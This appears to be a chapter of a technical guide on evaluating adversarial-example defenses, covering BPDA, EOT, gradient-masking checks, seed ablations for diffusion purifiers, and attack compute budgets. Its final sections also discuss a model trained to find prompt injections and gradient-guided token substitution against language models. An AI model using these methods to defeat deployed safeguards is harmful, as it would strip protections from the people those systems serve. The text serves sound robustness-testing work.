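Averaging gradients can also help against a model with no randomness. k-Winners-Take-All is a network layer that keeps only its largest values, which makes the loss jump constantly as the input changes. To attack this defense, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of each image. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

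### Rounding and shifting a single number

We can check all of this by hand when the "image" is one number. Let the model's loss be $z^2$, where $z$ is the number the model receives, and suppose the model makes a mistake whenever the loss exceeds 6. The input is 2.3, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.4.

The defense rounds to the nearest whole number, so at 2.3 the model receives 2 and the loss is 4. The true slope is zero, because 2.31 also rounds to 2, so PGD never moves. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and uses the slope of $z^2$ at $z=2$, which is 4. Because this slope is positive, the attacker moves up by a step of 0.15 to 2.45. This still rounds to 2, so the slope is 4 again, and the next step reaches 2.6. The defense rounds that to 3, the loss is 9, and the attack succeeds. An attacker who also ignored the rounding on the forward pass would have stopped at 2.45,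 because $2.45^2$ is just above 6, even though the defense still rounds 2.45 to 2.

Now let the defense add either 1 or −1, with equal probability, to an input of 0.3. The slope is $2 \times 1.3 = 2.6$ for one draw and $2 \times (-0.7) = -1.4$ for the other. An attacker who uses one draw per step goes the wrong way half the time. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = x^2+1$$

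and its slope at 0.3 is 0.6, exactly the average of 2.6 and −1.4. With 10 draws per step, the estimated slope has the wrong sign about 17% of the time, and with 40 draws about 2%.

An attacker needs both EOT and BPDA against a defense that randomly shifts its input and then rounds it. Suppose that the defense adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to 2.3 before rounding. The model then receives 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3, so the expected value of the loss $z^2$ is $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 9 = 5.5$. For inputs between 2 and 3, the expected loss rises with a slope of 5. EOT alone gives a slope of zero, because every draw ends in a rounding step with zero slope. The average of the gradients differs from the gradient of the average here because rounding makes the loss jump. With BPDA inside each draw, the attacker averages $2z$ and gets $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 6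 = 4.6$, which is close to the true slope and has the right sign.

### Reparameterization

Some purifiers search for a clean image in a loop, and the attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by only considering images that it would leave alone. Let $h$ be a differentiable function whose outputs the preprocessor does not change, so that $t(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. If the attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$, then

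$$f(t(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

and the loop disappears from the calculation.

Defense-GAN supplies such a function itself. It replaces each image with the nearest one that its generator $G$ can produce, so a perfect version would leave the generator's own images unchanged. Athalye and colleagues therefore looked for a $z$ that minimizes

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original $x$. The second is small when the classifier misclassifies the image, and $c$ sets their relative weight. The search took 50,000 steps and under a minute per image. It always succeeded, with changes 1.46 times as large on average as those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

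These images did not break the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so the condition $t(h(z)) = h(z)$, which holds in theory, did not hold in the code. The search moved the images slightly, and they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

### Nine defenses from one conference

These cases come from a survey of a single conference, ICLR 2018. Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, each under the threat model its developers had chosen. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

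The method needed to attack each of Guo and colleagues' image transformations depended on whether it was random, non-differentiable or both. Cropping and rescaling are random but differentiable, so EOT was enough. Reducing the number of brightness levels and JPEG compression are not usefully differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function on the backward pass. The two strongest transformations, one that refills dropped pixels and one that rebuilds the image from patches, are both random and non-differentiable, so they required both methods. The attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label 100% of the time.

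Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on their own random resizing and padding used a small set of fixed patterns and reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 32.8%, counting only images that it had originally classified correctly. They had dismissed covering all the patterns as impossible, but EOT only has to sample a few new ones at each step. With EOT, the accuracy fell to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on ten runs out of ten. The original attack had overfitted to its fixed set. (Gao and colleagues later found that plain PGD without averaging is enough against many defenses of this type.)

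The true gradient through PixelDefend tends to vanish because the defense's pixel-by-pixel search creates a very long chain of network evaluations. BPDA avoids this chain by treating PixelDefend as the identity function when computing gradients, which is a reasonable approximation because PixelDefend can change each pixel only slightly. This attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

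The 45% success rate against Defense-GAN, which leaves an accuracy of 55%, is harder to interpret. It can't be compared directly with the 47% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues list for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, because Defense-GAN's result is for handwritten digits and the other is for color photographs. The remaining robustness also seems to depend on inaccuracy in the purifier's search, which nobody designed as a defense. A tester should report 55% as the accuracy under the best attack so far.

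### When BPDA is too weak

After 2018, developers began to use these methods in their own evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen later defenses, nearly all of which developers had tested against some kind of adaptive attack, and substantially weakened every one using existing techniques.

Of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues studied, ME-Net is the most instructive for input defenses. It randomly drops a large share of the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest by matrix completion. Its developers attacked it with identity BPDA and repeated the attack from several random starting points. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and found accuracies of 35% for a standard model and 50% for an adversarially trained one. When they averaged each gradient over 40 random masks, the accuracies fell to 15% and 32%.

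Restarting the attack could not replace the averaging, because every restart still followed noisy gradients computed from one random mask at a time. The adversarially trained ME-Net also did worse than adversarial training without ME-Net, which reaches over 40% with the same network. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the weak attack also caused this result, because the developers had used it to generate the training images.

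Tramèr and colleagues then found that the identity was not a good approximation of ME-Net. The reconstruction hardly filled in the missing pixels, so the output looked like the masked image and not like the original. They tried a more careful attack that used the exact derivative of the mask and approximated only the reconstruction, but it did slightly worse. When they attacked the classifier without any preprocessing, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, so training on masked images had made the network itself a little more robust. This explains much of the 15% accuracy that remained.

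When a purifier is a neural network, its true gradient may be available, but it isn't always the best one to use. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put image compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked them in several ways with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. For BPDA, they used both the identity and a second network trained to imitate each compressor as stand-ins. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack.

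| Compressor | No attack | Attack that ignores the compressor | Compressor's own gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

(JPEG has no usable gradient of its own, so the figure in that column comes from a smoothed version.)

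Testing with only the compressor's own gradient would have made Hyperprior look almost perfectly robust, and testing with only the identity would have overstated CRDR's accuracy by a factor of two. HiFiC and CRDR invent plausible detail to make images look realistic, which is probably why the identity approximates them poorly. No column gives the lowest figure in every row, so the tester should run attacks with several kinds of gradient and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them.

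Identity BPDA with EOT has also become common outside image classification. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used it with 16 draws per step against a defense that adds noise to speech and then cleans the recording. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) applies it to a defense for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It is a sensible first attack, but the Hyperprior and CRDR results show that relying on it alone can overstate robustness.

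### Signs that an attack has failed

A failed attack and a robust defense produce the same high accuracy, so testers need other evidence to tell them apart. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. Pintor and colleagues add automatic checks, and the table combines the most useful signs from both.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing, or the calculation returns an error | A step has no derivative, or the numbers are too extreme for the computer | Find the step; use BPDA, or compute the loss from raw scores |
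| The loss changes a lot between near-identical inputs | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average over draws with EOT, or over small added noise |
| A single large step beats many small ones | The longer attack is stuck | Change the step size and starting points, then recheck the gradient |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | The gradient points the wrong way | Report the lower accuracy; try another stand-in |
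| Random sampling finds adversarial images that PGD misses | The gradient is useless near this image | Estimate it from differences in the loss |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The attack cannot use the extra room | Try another loss and plot accuracy against budget |
| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | The attack is broken | Repair it before reporting any robustness |
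| The attack beats the stand-in but not the real defense | The stand-in is too different | Run the real defense forward; build a closer stand-in |

The test with unlimited changes is the most decisive because we know in advance that the attack should succeed. The attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails has missed a solution that certainly exists. Black-box attacks are nearly as informative, because the best white-box attack should do at least as well as they do.

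Some of these signs appeared in the developers' own results. An adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under the developers' white-box attack, but adversarial images prepared on a different model cut it to 67%. BPDA later reduced it to 30%. Defense-GAN's developers attacked it by differentiating through the purifier's whole search. They fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much they could change the images.

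Pintor and colleagues recommend first checking about ten images for missing gradients and unstable losses, because either problem makes a full run a waste of time. After the full run, the tester looks for errors in the attack itself. Pintor and colleagues found such an error in four of the most widely used attack libraries, where the PGD code returned the last image it reached even if that image failed and an earlier one had succeeded. Keeping the best image found during the run fixes this. If the attack still fails, the tester runs it without a perturbation budget.

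Following this order, they retested a defense that applies JPEG compression to every image. Its developers could not differentiate the compression, so they had attacked the classifier alone and then passed the adversarial images through the defense, where accuracy was 74%. In the retest, 78% of images showed the last sign in the table. BPDA and a stronger loss reduced accuracy to 1%.

A nonzero gradient may still be useless to an attacker. In the AutoAdvExBench experiments, one agent got around a non-differentiable step by writing a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran without errors, but the attack made no progress. Räber and colleagues tested for this problem by replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and running 400 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 78.7% with the random numbers and 79.2% with the real gradient, so the real gradient had contained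 no useful information.

A finer test compares the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss. The tester picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 and a small distance $\eta$, and checks whether

$$v^\top \nabla_x L(x) \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

For a randomized defense, both measurements must use the same random draws, or the difference will mostly reflect the randomness. *DRIFT* (2025) runs this check on a defense for image classifiers, with ten directions per image and distances from 0.0001 to 0.01. The two sides differ by only about 0.001 to 0.01, and the gradients are neither tiny nor huge. *DRIFT* concludes that the defense doesn't mask its gradients.

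### Why passing the checks does not prove robustness

The comparison in *DRIFT* covers a very small neighborhood. Changing every value in a 224×224 color image by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12, over a thousand times the largest distance in that test. A gradient that is accurate at the smaller scale can be useless at the larger one, as happens with k-Winners-Take-All. Tramèr and colleagues found that its loss stays roughly flat over tiny plateaus and then jumps, so the gradient is accurate within a plateau but doesn't predict the loss beyond it.

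Every sign in the table is based on how an earlier attack failed, but a new defense may make attacks fail in a new way. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. An attack that passes every check has none of these faults, but a different attack might still succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues describe such a case with The Odds are Odd, a detector that adds noise to an image and flags it as an attack if the model's scores change too much. Its developers tested it with PGD and EOT and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in that evaluation. But PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong label, and the detector was responding to that confidence. They kept EOT but changed the attack's goal, so that the adversarial image had to produce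 the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught none of the attacks, and the classifier was wrong every time.

Räber and colleagues argue that the robustness of the compressor CRDR is not due to gradient masking, because attacks using its own gradient worked better than attacks using either stand-in at 8/255, and its accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew. Yet when they raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 400 in a test on 5,000 images, its accuracy dropped from 24.4% to 6.5%. The gradient was good enough for the attack, but 10 steps were too few.

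## Testing whether randomness adds robustness

A stochastic preprocessing defense changes an attacked image's pixels, which may destroy the attacker's pattern, and makes the change unpredictable, which may stop the attacker from planning around it. A defense that always rotated images by 37 degrees would do only the first. A tester can't tell from a single robust accuracy how much each effect contributes, so they have to vary the randomness and leave the transformation alone. One way is to run an attack that doesn't account for the randomness. Another is to fix the defense's seed so that it makes the same random choices every time.

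### Attacks without averaging

If randomness hinders attackers, an attack that ignores it should do much worse than one that averages over it with EOT. Gao and colleagues tested this on five defenses that earlier researchers had broken using averaged gradients. They reran the published attack code with a single gradient per step, changing the number of steps and the step size where necessary. The table lists the number of gradient computations, which is the number of steps times the draws per step.

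| Defense | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning inside the network | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| The Odds are Odd | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

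Only the first two defenses in the table transform the input at random before classifying it, and k-Winners-Take-All has no randomness, so the table provides less evidence about preprocessing than its length suggests. Gao and colleagues also tested random rotation between −90 and 90 degrees on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Attacks with 50 gradient computations per image succeeded every time, whether they used ten steps of five random draws or 50 steps of one.

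Plain PGD works here because it partly averages out the randomness across its steps. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes from one to the next, so successive gradients are like several random draws at the same point, and their errors partly cancel. Gao and colleagues show in their appendix that PGD without EOT does best with small steps, while PGD with EOT can take larger ones because its gradients are less noisy. For random cropping, they cut the step size to a hundredth of its earlier value. A tester who switches EOT off without retuning the step size may wrongly conclude that the randomness added a lot of robustness.

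EOT helped when there was more randomness. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that add Gaussian noise to the image, and tried to force one particular wrong label. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, EOT with 100 steps of ten noise draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while plain PGD with 1,000 steps of one draw each succeeded on 34.8%. Both attacks used 1,000 gradient computations. With a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps.

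Gao and colleagues recommend trying standard attacks first, because if plain PGD breaks a defense, the defense didn't have enough randomness to make it robust. They don't suggest dropping EOT from the final test. If plain PGD fails, the tester needs EOT to find out whether noisy gradients were the cause.

### Robustness and invariance

The fine-tuning that keeps a highly randomized defense accurate also teaches the model to ignore the transformation. Gao and colleagues call a model invariant if

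$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } \theta \text{ and every input } x$$

where $F$ returns the predicted label. If this held exactly, the defense would do nothing, because the defended model would give the same answer as the undefended one on every image, including attacked images. Gao and colleagues argue that real defenses move toward this condition as they recover accuracy.

They illustrate the argument with a classifier whose input is a single number $x$. One class is normally distributed around −1 and the other around +1, both with variance 1, and the classifier goes by the sign of $x$. It is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. Suppose that an attacker can shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$. The classifier now survives only if $x$ is more than 0.5 on the correct side of zero, which has probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69.1%. Gao and colleagues measure robustness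 as the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct:

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi(1)} = \frac{0.691}{0.841} = 82.2\%$$

The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 to every input. This centers the first class on the decision boundary, so the classifier gets half of it wrong, and moves the second class away from the boundary. Retraining then shifts the boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the new class centers. Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over an unlimited number of draws, which cancels the noise and leaves the original classifier.

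| Stage | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share of initially correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| After retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| After unlimited voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

In the last column, the defense helps at first and then loses its advantage as accuracy recovers. The middle column, which counts all inputs, shows no benefit at any stage. The columns differ because the last one leaves out the many inputs close to the boundary that the noise had already caused the model to misclassify. This supports Gao and colleagues' view that the apparent robustness of such defenses comes from the errors the defenses introduce. Testers should therefore always report accuracy under attack as a share of all inputs.

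Gao and colleagues prove that robustness falls strictly as invariance rises, but only within this one-dimensional setting. The evidence that the trade-off is more general comes from their experiments on images. They tested BaRT on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, applying up to six of its 25 transformations in random order, including noise, blurring, a swirl effect and rounding of pixel values. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the same attack that had often failed before now succeeded nearly every time. Robustness dropped sharply before the model regained most of its accuracy, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have kept both.

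The attack on BaRT used 200 steps without EOT. A stronger attack might have done better before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows the direction of the change but probably overstates its size.

Gao and colleagues found the same trend with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, this time with an attack that averaged over 20 noise draws per step. At a noise level of 0.25, an ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 14.7%, and the attack produced its chosen label on 1.1% of images. This resistance had no practical value because the model was close to guessing among ten classes. After training on noisy images, clean accuracy was 77.9% and the attack succeeded on 29.5% of images.

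The trained models did keep some robustness. Attack success fell from 63.1% at the lowest noise level to 12.3% at the highest, but clean accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 56.7%. High accuracy requires a model to be invariant to the defense's randomness only on clean images, so a defense could avoid this trade-off if its randomness disrupted only attacked images. Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future work.

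Gao and colleagues doubt that diffusion purifiers meet that goal. They compare DiffPure's added noise to the random number in their example, and its denoising to the retraining that removes the benefit. They argue that DiffPure would add no robustness if its denoising were perfect. They couldn't test this because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

### Fixing DiffPure's noise

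Two groups with more computing power fixed the noise in diffusion purifiers and reached conflicting conclusions. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made DiffPure use the same initial noise on every run. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67%, compared with 88% for the original. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising rather than randomness.

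They found even smaller differences for two other defenses. For randomized smoothing, fixing the noise did not change robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies. However, using a fixed and known set of noise patterns invalidates the certificate. An energy-based purifier, which nudges each noisy image toward higher probability under its own model of images, was almost equally robust with fixed and fresh noise.

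Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They used a smaller diffusion model with the DiffPure procedure, which adds noise at the start and a little fresh noise at every denoising step. They told the attacker none, some or all of these random values and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

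| Random values the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Initial noise | 45.4% |
| Noise in the denoising steps | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Knowing only the initial noise helped the attacker little, because the noise in the denoising steps still made the result unpredictable. A version without noise in its denoising steps lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise. Liu and colleagues concluded that diffusion purifiers resist attack mainly through randomness and are weak at removing an attacker's changes.

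In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) ran a similar test with the noise fixed in both stages. The table compares the three studies.

| | Lucas and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liu and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise they report fixing | Initial noise | Both stages | Both stages |
| Gradients | DiffPure's published attack code | Exact, through the whole purifier | Exact, through the whole purifier |
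| Accuracy with fresh noise | 88% | 60.3% without EOT, 47.3% with EOT | 71.9% without EOT, 59.3% with EOT |
| Accuracy with fixed, known noise | 67% | 16.8% | 23.7% |

Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component. If the noise in the denoising steps stayed random in their test, the attacker still faced an unpredictable defense, and the 67% accuracy doesn't measure DiffPure without randomness. The small effect of the initial noise in Liu and colleagues' results would then help explain why the accuracy was high.

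The attacks also differed in strength. Lucas and colleagues' attack barely affected the random version, leaving it at 88% accuracy, very close to the 89.3% clean accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure. With exact gradients and EOT, Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 56.0%. A weak attack can make fixed and random defenses look similar because it fails against both. It may also explain why three noise patterns were as hard to attack as an unlimited supply, even though an attacker who knows all three can average their gradients exactly with little computation.

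The software may also have favored the random version. Lucas and colleagues took their attack from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack's mode for random defenses accepted an adversarial image after the defense had misclassified it once, even if the defense usually classified it correctly. When they made it choose the image that the defense misclassified most often over 20 runs, DiffPure's measured accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3%. This fault can't affect a fully fixed defense, because such a defense gives the same answer every time.

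For diffusion purifiers, the later studies are therefore stronger evidence. Both fixed all the noise, calculated exact gradients and found that most of the measured robustness disappeared. Their results on fresh noise differ by about 12 points. Step size may be part of the reason, since Liu and colleagues moved each pixel by 2/255 per step, while Liu and Wei moved it by only about 0.27/255.

Liu and Wei also tested an ImageNet purifier at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell from 59.0% under EOT to 29.5% with fixed noise. They lacked the computing power for exact gradients on ImageNet and used BPDA instead, so both figures could be too high.

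### Compression of the attacker's changes

The 23.7% that survived in Liu and Wei's test can't come from unpredictability, because the attacker knew every random value. Liu and Wei explain it by compression. For a fixed set of random values, they purify a clean image $x_0$ and a slightly changed copy $x_0 + \eta$, and compare the distance between the two results with the size of the original change:

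$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|t(x_0+\eta) - t(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

A compression rate (CR) of 0.23 means that the purifier shrinks the attacker's perturbation to 23% of its original size before the input reaches the classifier.

The comparison is with the purified clean image rather than the original. Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from their clean versions, although developers often describe it as restoring them. For attacked CIFAR-10 images, the $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image rose from about 1.1 before purification to about 3.6 after it. Most of this movement came from the purifier's own noise. Purified copies of one image were widely scattered when the noise varied, but slightly different versions of an image ended up close together when the noise was fixed.

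If compression explains the remaining robustness, a purifier that compresses more should be more robust when its noise is fixed. Liu and Wei compared three ways of running the same diffusion model:

| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the start and in every denoising step | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| No noise at the start | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
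| No noise in the denoising steps | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

They made the predictions without attacking the purifier. They searched for the smallest change to each purified clean image that would fool the classifier, then calculated how many images could withstand the attacker's budget after compression. The predicted ranking is right, and the predicted numbers are fairly close. The two largest predictions are too high, possibly because the compression rate comes from random changes, while an attacker looks for changes that the purifier compresses less.

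Leaving out the initial noise raised the fixed-noise accuracy from 23.7% to 34.9%. This counts against Nie and colleagues' explanation, which gives that noise the main role. Liu and Wei attribute the compression to the denoising steps, which pull nearby images toward more probable ones. Their analysis suggests that denoising shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural but largely preserves changes that lead to another plausible image. An attacker might exploit the second kind of change, and Gao and colleagues criticize DiffPure's original evaluation for not including a search for adversarial images that are probable under the diffusion model.

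### The value of hidden noise

The studies don't settle how much unpredictability protects against an attacker who doesn't know the noise. Liu and Wei attribute the whole gap between fixed and fresh noise to gradient masking, which implies that a better attack could close it. But Liu and colleagues treat the gap as a form of robustness that developers could increase.

Let $e(x',t)$ be 1 if the defended model misclassifies the attacked image $x'$ under draw $t$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who doesn't know the draw must choose one image for all of them, while an attacker who knows it can choose a different image for each. Therefore

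$$\max_{x'} E_t[e(x',t)] \;\le\; E_t\left[\max_{x'} e(x',t)\right]$$

Results with fixed and fresh noise can differ even for a perfect attacker. Suppose a defense has two equally likely draws, and one fails only if the attacker brightens the image and the other only if the attacker darkens it. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, but one who has to guess succeeds half the time, even with better gradients. So part of the gap between fixed and fresh noise may be real robustness, though it protects only against a limited number of attempts. Lucas and colleagues show that resubmitting an image gives the attacker another chance at a draw that fails.

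In Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the best attack always pushes the number toward the boundary, whatever the noise, so the example can't show this effect. In images, the best direction seems to depend heavily on the noise. Liu and Wei measured how similar the directions of perturbations made for different draws were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Perturbations made for two different fixed seeds scored 0.08, while a perturbation made with EOT and one made for the actual seed scored 0.17. When they prepared attacks for one seed and tested them on another, robust accuracy was 77.4%.

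These low scores fit both explanations. EOT might point the wrong way because it averages too few draws, or because no direction works well for most of them. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate the two. They restricted the purifier to 128 known sets of random values and averaged the gradients over all 128, which eliminated sampling error. The resulting perturbation still raised the loss much less than one made for a single known set. This suggests that the draws do conflict, but each perturbation came from a single gradient step. A longer attack might find an image that fools the model under most of the 128 sets.

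Adding randomness to a defense doesn't conclusively show whether randomness makes it more robust, either. Liu and colleagues put extra random steps into DiffPure, which raised robust accuracy from 56.0% to 59.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 85.3%. The attack averaged ten draws against both versions, but a noisier defense needs more draws for an equally good gradient, so the extra 3.8 points might disappear with more averaging. They improved robustness more clearly by strengthening the purification itself. They trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes, which raised accuracy both against attackers who knew the noise and against those who didn't.

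Liu and colleagues' figures of 47.3% for hidden noise and 16.8% for known noise are both upper limits, so 16.8% isn't a guaranteed minimum for hidden noise.

### Running the ablation

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. To ablate randomness, the tester should run the defense with one fixed seed, with a few seeds and with fresh seeds, and attack each version with and without EOT.

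| Defense | Attack without EOT | Attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed, known to the attacker | Measures the transformation without unpredictability | Should give the same result, because every draw is identical |
| A few seeds, such as 2, 3, 10 and 100, with the list known to the attacker | Uses one seed from the list at each step | Averages over every seed on the list |
| Fresh seeds, with only their distribution known | Shows whether plain PGD is enough | Gives the main result for an attacker who doesn't know the noise |

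The tester first has to find every source of randomness, including noise inside the denoising loop. Setting one seed at the start may not control them all, and reusing that seed at every denoising step would change the defense by repeating the noise. Liu and Wei calculate a separate seed for each step from a base seed, the image's batch number and the step number. Running the same image twice should then give exactly the same output. If the two results in the first row of the table differ by more than rounding error, some randomness is probably still active.

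One seed could be unusually easy or hard to attack, so the tester should repeat the first row with several seeds. Liu and Wei used three and found a standard deviation of 0.7 points. They also checked that fixing the seed hardly changed clean accuracy, which was 85.8% with fixed noise and 86.0% with fresh noise. A large difference would mean the two versions are not comparable.

The few-seed runs show whether the draws conflict. The attacker should average over the whole list of seeds at each step, and the tester should then measure accuracy on every seed in the list. This average has no sampling error, so if accuracy rises as the list grows, either the draws conflict or the attack needs more steps. The tester can rule out the second explanation by adding steps until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy stays low for long lists but is high with fresh seeds, the EOT attack on fresh seeds is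 probably using too few draws.

Each version needs its own step size, since the best value depends on how noisy the gradients are. Runs with and without EOT should also use the same number of gradient computations, as in Gao and colleagues' smoothing test. If the product uses a majority vote, the final test must use the same number of votes.

Fixing the seed also lets the tester check the attack without relying on gradients. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six random directions around an image, test a grid of points along them within the budget, and run PGD in the same small region. On an undefended model, PGD with ten restarts found an adversarial image whenever any method did. On k-Winners-Take-All, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images and 20 runs found 91%, while the grid found 95%. If the grid finds adversarial images that PGD misses, the fixed-seed accuracy is too high,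 and the tester needs to repair the attack before making any comparisons.

Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 results fill in three cells of the table. Accuracy was 23.7% with a fixed seed, 71.9% with fresh seeds and no EOT, and 59.3% with fresh seeds and EOT. Averaging with EOT removed 12.6 of the 48.2 points that separated fresh noise from fixed noise. The few-seed runs would help show how much of the remaining 35.6 points comes from conflict between draws and how much from averaging only 15 draws. If the developer claims robustness against an attacker who doesn't know the random values, the tester should report 59.3% as the strongest attack result so far, alongside 23.7% for the case where the seed leaks or the attacker can predict it.

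## Choosing the attack and its compute budget

Measured robust accuracy depends partly on how long the attack ran, as Räber and colleagues found when they gave PGD more steps against the compressor CRDR. Testers therefore need a way to measure attack effort and a reason to stop.

### Units of effort

| Unit | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient computations | Steps × EOT draws per step × restarts | Gradients through a large purifier take far longer than others |
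| Model queries | Every run of the model, including each copy that the defense makes | One query to an AI agent can set off many model calls |
| Tokens | All text that an attacking language model reads and writes | A better model gets further with the same number |
| GPU-hours | Number of GPUs × hours | Some GPUs do much more work in an hour |
| Human hours | Number of people × hours | Skill, and how much of the work software does |

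For a randomized image classifier, the attack's compute budget is usually best measured in gradient computations, because another tester can repeat the same number on any hardware. For example, PGD with 100 steps, 20 random draws per step and five restarts uses 10,000 gradient computations per image. Testers can use the attack's GPU-hours to judge whether they have enough compute to repeat it.

GPU-hours are a poor guide to an attack's strength. Räber and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours on a BPDA attack with a trained stand-in for a diffusion purifier. Accuracy was 69% under this attack and 68% on clean images, so the stand-in's gradients were useless. They then attacked a shortened version of the purifier using its true gradient and EOT. This attack took 96 GPU-hours on 64 images that the system had classified correctly, and accuracy on them fell to about 28%.

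Testers should also report the compute used to develop an attack separately from the compute used to run it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Once trained, it can attack a new target with a limited number of queries, so a query count alone would make the attack seem to need little compute.

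### Searching over text

PGD suits images because pixel values are nearly continuous, so a small step changes the loss roughly as the gradient predicts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't move a token slightly. They have to replace it with a different one, and the gradient gives only a rough forecast of what will happen:

$$L(x_{i\to v}) - L(x) \approx (e_v - e_{x_i})^\top\,\nabla_{e_i} L(x)$$

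Here $x_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$, and $e_v$ is a vector with a 1 for token $v$ and a 0 for every other token. The forecast assumes that the loss changes linearly between the old token and the new one. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, a small change in wording can change a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. A defense that changes characters at random adds another difficulty, because one altered letter can split a token into several, and the gradients at the new tokens then don't correspond directly to anything in the attacker's original text.

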